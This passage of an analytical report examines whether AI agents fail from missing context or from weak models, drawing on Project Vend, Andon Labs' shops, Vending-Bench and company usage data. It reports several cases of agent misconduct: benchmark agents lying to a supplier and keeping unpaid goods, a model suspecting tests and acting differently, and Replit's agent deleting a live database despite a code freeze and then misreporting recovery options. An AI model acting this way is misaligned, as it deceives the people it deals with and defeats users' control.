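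The shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid because it had quoted prices without researching the cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sell online for $15, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Most of Claudius's bad deals began with a customer's request. Employees persuaded it to issue discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made no sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

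Very little of this happened because Claudius could not get the facts. It could have looked up the price of tungsten, and customers told it about the discounts and the free Coke Zero in the fridge next to its $3 cans. It failed to look for some facts and did not use others. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests, and says that many of the mistakes very likely came from weak scaffolding. The shop's history was too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius depended on its notes, and memory was a substantial problem.

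Andon Labs had similar results with its other agents. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

### Better models, better software and bored customers

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists many other changes made in the same months.

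| Change | Problem it addressed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock records always show what each item cost | Selling below cost | Not measured separately |
| Claudius must check prices and delivery times before quoting | Hasty, over-optimistic quotes | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| A second agent acts as chief executive | Discounts and gifts | Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
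| A third agent designs and orders merchandise | One agent doing everything | Many profitable products |
| Andon Labs buys a laser etching machine | Costly engraving of cubes | Some cubes became profitable |

Anthropic says the mandatory checks were among the changes that helped most, and compares them to the procedures that give a company its institutional memory. It is less impressed by the chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model as Claudius. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic thinks the business may have made money in spite of Cash. A supervisor that shares an agent's weaknesses is unlikely to catch many of its mistakes.

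Showing Claudius the cost of each item is the clearest case of a scaffold supplying missing context. The new Claudius saw what it had paid for a cube every time, whereas the old one had to find and remember the figure. Sonnet 3.7 would presumably have sold fewer cubes at a loss if it had been given the same screen. People who had watched the first version fail came up with the screen, so the shop improved because of the operators' experience as well as the new model.

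The customers also changed. Anthropic's employees gradually tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which made the environment easier without any improvement in the agent. The system faced determined new customers when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try it in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how the newsroom's agent, which started with $1,000, ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

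Some failures in Anthropic's offices also continued after the upgrade. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A web search could have found both laws, but as with the tungsten, the agents did not recognize that there was anything to check.

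### A store with rent and employees

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the concept and the stock and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped with the lease and permits, and that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then found an employee to come in at the last minute. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports other problems, including missing price tags and repeated over-ordering of candles.

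In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it and needed a reminder. When it needed the policy, Luna was missing context that it could have looked up.

The store's finances are a poor guide to Luna's ability. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), relaying a local reporter's account, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. But humans chose the neighborhood and signed the lease, and the rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That is $90,000 a year, almost as much as the $100,000 Luna started with. The founders never expected the store to be lucrative, and an experienced human manager might have lost money there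 too.

Good results are just as hard to interpret. An agent called Mona runs Andon Labs' other shop, a café in Stockholm. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports strong early trade, but some of the customers may have come because an AI was running the café. Neither shop can be compared with an otherwise identical one managed by a human or an older model.

### The same vending machine for every model

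The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested every model on the same simulated vending machine business, which was simple from day to day but ran for a long time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These failures did not tend to happen when the model's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

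The current version includes more of the problems that Andon Labs had seen in real shops. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds (Andon Labs, *Vending-Bench 2*). An agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The scores below are averages over several runs and come mainly from the *Vending-Bench 2* page and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

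| Series | Final balance, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5.1 $5,422; Fable 5.2 $9,628 |
| Grok | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at $15,515. In September, Andon Labs' trend line showed the best score rising by $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, almost four times the record.

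Nobody rebuilt the shop's software or wrote new procedures between these models, so the rise is much stronger evidence than Project Vend's recovery that the model itself makes a difference. At least some of the rise comes from handling a difficult environment better. GPT-5.1, an older model, trusted suppliers too much and once paid one that had gone out of business. Andon Labs says the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

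A higher bank balance doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling messy conditions better and how much from better planning or fewer mistakes. To measure relative degradation, Andon Labs would need to run the same models with honest suppliers and punctual deliveries. The original Vending-Bench can't serve as the clean version, because it used a different scoring system and had weaker planning tools.

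An agent can also raise its balance through conduct that could ruin a real shop. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Real suppliers might find out and stop selling to the shop. Such tricks aren't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra earned one and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

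Newer models may also recognize the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account that Fable 5.2 remembered details of the benchmark's paper and suspected a trap when a supplier closed or a customer complained. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of its low score to this caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.2 suspects tests more often than other recent Claude models do, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real settings harder to predict.

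The simulation, like the tests with simulated users, leaves out tacit context, such as that one office orders nothing in August or that a certain customer always disputes the bill. A model could learn to run the simulated machine well and still need months of help with a real one.

### How a trial could separate the causes

The rising scores on Vending-Bench suggest that some of Project Vend's recovery came from the newer models, but we can't tell from them how much. Anthropic compared an old model in a poor setup with a new model in a better one. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setup, it would also have to run the old model in the better setup and the new model in the poor one. The weekly profits in this table are invented.

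| | First-phase tools and procedures | Second-phase tools and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | −$50 | $40 |
| Newer model | $0 | $120 |

The first and last results alone show an improvement of $170. All four show that the newer model adds $50 in the poor setup and $80 in the better one, while the better setup adds $90 with the older model and $120 with the newer one. Making both changes adds $30 more than the sum of the gains from making each alone, so no single percentage of the improvement can be attributed to the model.

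Anthropic could run such a trial on its four machines by randomly assigning a model and a setup to each machine every month or so. Each period should begin with fresh stock and settled debts, because a discount promised under one model could hurt the profits of the next. The operators would have to stop improving the setup during the trial and record every time they stepped in, since an employee who quietly cancels a bad order makes the weaker model look better. Using new customers who don't know which model they are dealing with would guard against customer boredom, which helped Claudius.

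The draw could also assign half of the machines a file with everything the staff had learned about their customers and suppliers. If the file helped the newer model much less than the older one, the newer model would probably be finding more of those facts for itself, or managing better without them.

For its trials with developers, METR is considering higher pay, fixed tasks, and a design that assigns each person to work with or without AI throughout. Another option is to give everyone AI and randomly assign either last year's model or this year's. Far fewer people would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI. Before the assignment, a maintainer could rate how much each task depends on knowledge that isn't written down. If the newer model cut the time on self-contained tasks by 40% but on tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge by only 10%, models would be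 improving more slowly on work with missing context. The main practical obstacle is that AI companies withdraw old models, so researchers would need to start while both are still available.

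## Company reports, usage data and surveys

Companies that build or run agents have records of millions of ordinary runs, with real tools, old files and colleagues who forget to mention things. No trial is as realistic. But the records cover only the tasks users chose to hand over, and companies decide which results to publish.

### Ten steps, then a person

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how their systems work. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot.

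Most of these agents do little on their own. In 68% of the 60 survey responses on this point, the agent runs for at most ten steps before a person steps in, and in 47% it runs for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the order of the work in advance. For example, one team's agent prepares insurance approvals by looking up the patient's coverage, then reviewing medical necessity, then identifying risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox.

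Short runs give step errors less room to build up, and a person who checks in every few steps can also supply a missing fact or spot a stale file. Because the limit helps prevent all three kinds of failure, we can't infer from these systems' success which kind would be most common without it.

Reliability was the main obstacle. Asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, while 17% chose compliance. Seven of the teams interviewed lacked good test sets and relied on experts to check the agent's work. Five found that errors grew as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Five had trouble fitting the agent into older systems with their own security and compliance rules.

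Missing context isn't on that list, perhaps because the teams had already dealt with it. Teams whose agents serve outside customers often work out beforehand what the agent will need to know, and let it search only the document stores they have set up for it.

Newer models didn't always help. One team had to keep old models running beside new ones because its prompts and tests depended on how the old models behaved. This made upgrading harder, but it doesn't mean the newer models were worse at handling a messy environment.

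Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and professional networks, and they deliberately studied agents that had at least reached a pilot. Their survey would probably miss a team that gave up because nobody could write down what its agent needed to know. They also ran the survey only once, when the best models available to these teams included Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, had surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024, but the two surveys covered different people, so they can't establish a trend. Measuring one would require asking the same teams the same questions every year, including the teams that have since given up.

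### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

AI developers can follow their own products over time. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 turns that its coding agent, Claude Code, had completed and 500,000 that a person had interrupted.

Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to ask about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get a password or other access in 12%. So about a quarter of the stops involved something the agent lacked, or nearly half if diagnostic information and test results count.

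People most often interrupted Claude to give "missing technical context or corrections" (32%). This category combines context failures with step errors, so it is little help in comparing them. A user who types "use the other database" may be supplying a fact that Claude never had or correcting a choice that it should have got right.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it detects some missing context, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

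Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions doesn't show that the agent needed less context from its users, because all of it could have come from users correcting fewer ordinary mistakes. The product and its users' habits were also changing.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, because they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. A company's interruption rate could therefore rise because its staff became more skilled, even if the agent stayed the same.

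The 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted agent turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that capability wasn't the only cause and that users trust agents with less than the agents could handle.

Users also keep agents away from some of the messiest conditions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These customers have mostly avoided one of METR's messiness factors, the possibility of irreversible mistakes, so their records provide little evidence of how agents would cope with it.

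### DeepMind's 88%

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the share of pull requests engineers handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The 88% appears to be the remaining pull requests, so it isn't a failure rate. It would include changes that an agent wrote almost entirely and an engineer adjusted by one line, as well as changes that nobody tried to delegate.

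The same numbers can support very different headlines. Fully delegated changes grew by 59% in five months, while the remainder shrank by 5%.

AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, so the amount of code an agent writes is a poor measure of how much it can do alone. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI generates 75% of new code across Google, up from 25% in 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that one complex code migration went six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Semafor considers this kind of claim nearly impossible to check.

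DeepMind's staff still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why training runs go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report that the 88% comes from, says that AI research has not sped up significantly from end to end and that people remain involved in the parts being automated. People may stay involved because agents lack judgement, because agents lack knowledge of past experiments, or because DeepMind wants a human to decide, and the 88% covers all three cases.

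### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks on their own. Its figures are more useful here because they group tasks by how long a person would need.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 | Fall in the share not completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

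Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's long-run trend on clean tasks. Research inside a company involves shared infrastructure, half-documented tools and decisions made in meetings. If messiness and missing context had stopped agents from improving at real work, these figures should have risen much less.

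These estimates still come from the company that makes the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, describes a similar measurement in which an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and a classifier could easily miss those.

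Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Without help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A monitoring agent can find most of what it needs in the logs, whereas code for a serving system has to fit many earlier decisions. Missing context could explain the gap, but the coding is probably harder in other ways too.

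The best sign that agents are recovering context is a drop in requests for human help at OpenAI, described in the September report. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that grew to make up for the decline. Researchers had been asking colleagues about the quirks of OpenAI's own systems, which no model could have learned from public text, and many of them now seem to ask an agent instead. Better documentation may explain part of the decline, and the questions researchers still ask colleagues may be the ones whose answers nobody has written down.

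Outsiders can seldom check any of this. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers.

### Rewrites that came with an answer key

Agents rewrote some very large programs during 2026, which may seem odd if missing context is such an obstacle. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

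A rewrite differs from most projects because a working version already exists. The old code specifies what the new code must do, including details that nobody remembers deciding. Engineers can also test the new code by giving both versions the same input and comparing the results.

Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that agents at Google replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder with Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The new decoder produced identical video, which is an unusually clear test of success, and ran 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version. Agents are also rewriting more than 800,000 lines of the core of Fuchsia, one of Google's operating systems, but that code is still going through audits, emulation tests and review. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that an operating system works,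 because it also has to deal with hardware, timing and other programs.

An agent that faithfully rewrites a program doesn't need to know why an odd-looking line is there. For example, a developer in METR's 2025 trial described a line that was there for compatibility. If the agent reproduces what that line does, the program stays compatible.

These projects are strong evidence that agents make few errors per step on long tasks and are good at recovering context from code. They provide very little evidence about how agents handle tacit context, because earlier programmers had already turned what they knew into software. An agent asked to design Bun's next feature would have no old version to copy. GitHub's project may have involved more design decisions like this, since a rebuild can change what a program does, but its length alone doesn't show that it did.

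### Who says that context is the bottleneck?

Many people in the industry say that a lack of context, rather than the model, now holds agents back. Some of them profit if customers believe this, including companies that sell data platforms, business search or consulting to help customers organize their knowledge. The claim also suits AI developers, because it implies that a disappointing agent needs better access to the customer's data. OpenAI's Lopopolo and Anthropic have both made versions of it. These interests don't make the claim false, and Epoch AI and Patel, who sell neither models nor data software, make related arguments.

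Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that teams achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than through advances in models. Accenture, IBM and SAP, which sell consulting or business software, helped fund the research. A more serious problem is that 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models made by others. These teams could switch models but couldn't repair the one they had, so most of the fixes they could describe were bound to involve other parts of the system.

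The widely cited claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project that began at MIT and develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

According to the report, 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools built for their business, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into production. On these figures, 75% of the organizations that ran a pilot had not reached production. The 95% figure is higher because it includes organizations that never started a pilot. "Fail" is also a strong word for a project that had shown no measurable effect on profits within a few months.

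The report blames tools that don't retain feedback or adapt to how a company works, and presents NANDA's own framework as part of the solution. This diagnosis may be right, but Pan and colleagues describe the study as one of business executives' views. An executive may know that a pilot was disappointing without knowing whether the agent lacked a fact, had a broken tool or made a mistake. The figure also describes the first half of 2025, and without repeating the study with the same definitions, we can't tell whether newer models have changed it.

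Controlled evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Withholding a necessary fact makes agents perform much worse, but adding general instruction files to a complete request barely helped coding agents. A company's agents can fail on one task because they lack context and on another because the model isn't capable enough.

### Replit's deleted database

The cause of a failure may not be obvious even when the facts are public. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent made by Replit, a coding company, when the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

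The agent had its instructions and disobeyed them, which looks like a step error. It could reach the live data only because Replit hadn't separated that data from the development copy, which is a fault in the environment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation. This missing context may explain the false statement about restoring the data.

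Ezell and colleagues suggest classifying a borderline cause by the fix it calls for, but that doesn't settle this case because Replit announced a fix for each possible cause. It began separating the two databases, made the agent search the documentation, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. The agent said it had panicked, but this doesn't help identify the cause, since a model can make up a reason after the fact.

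A more capable model might well have respected the freeze. Separate databases would have protected the data whatever the model did. If a survey allowed only one cause per failure, respondents could attribute this incident to the model, the infrastructure or the documentation, and their choice would probably depend on which of these they worked on.

### Better agents get harder work

Suppose the online shop has its agent handle 1,000 refunds a year. At first, staff send it mostly ordinary ones. When a better model arrives, they trust it with many more refunds that involve special arrangements, like the hotel's. The numbers are invented.

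| | Last year's agent | This year's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 36 of 900 wrong (4%) | 12 of 600 wrong (2%) |
| Special arrangements | 64 of 100 wrong (64%) | 88 of 400 wrong (22%) |
| All refunds | 100 of 1,000 wrong (10%) | 100 of 1,000 wrong (10%) |

The shop's overall failure rate stays the same, even though the new agent fails half as often as the old one on ordinary refunds and about a third as often on special arrangements. The agent improved most on special arrangements, but they now account for 88% of failures, up from 64%. Anyone who sorted the failures by cause might therefore wrongly report that missing context had become a bigger obstacle.

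The bias can also make an agent look better than it is. If staff had stopped giving last year's agent the special arrangements, its failure rate would have dropped from 10% to 4% even though the agent had not improved, and a vendor could publish that drop as a success.

Changes in which tasks people give to agents probably push success rates both down and up. OpenAI found its researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks as 2026 went on, which would hold success rates down. The researchers presumably also learned which tasks to keep for themselves as they used agents more, which would push the rates up. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes, because two four-hour tasks can depend on very different amounts of unwritten knowledge.

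A company could avoid much of this by keeping a random sample of the tasks its staff did last year, including those they never gave to an agent, along with the files as they were at the time. It could then run every new model on the same sample. Colleagues who know the unwritten arrangements would have to be available each time to answer questions, without volunteering information that the previous model needed but did not request.
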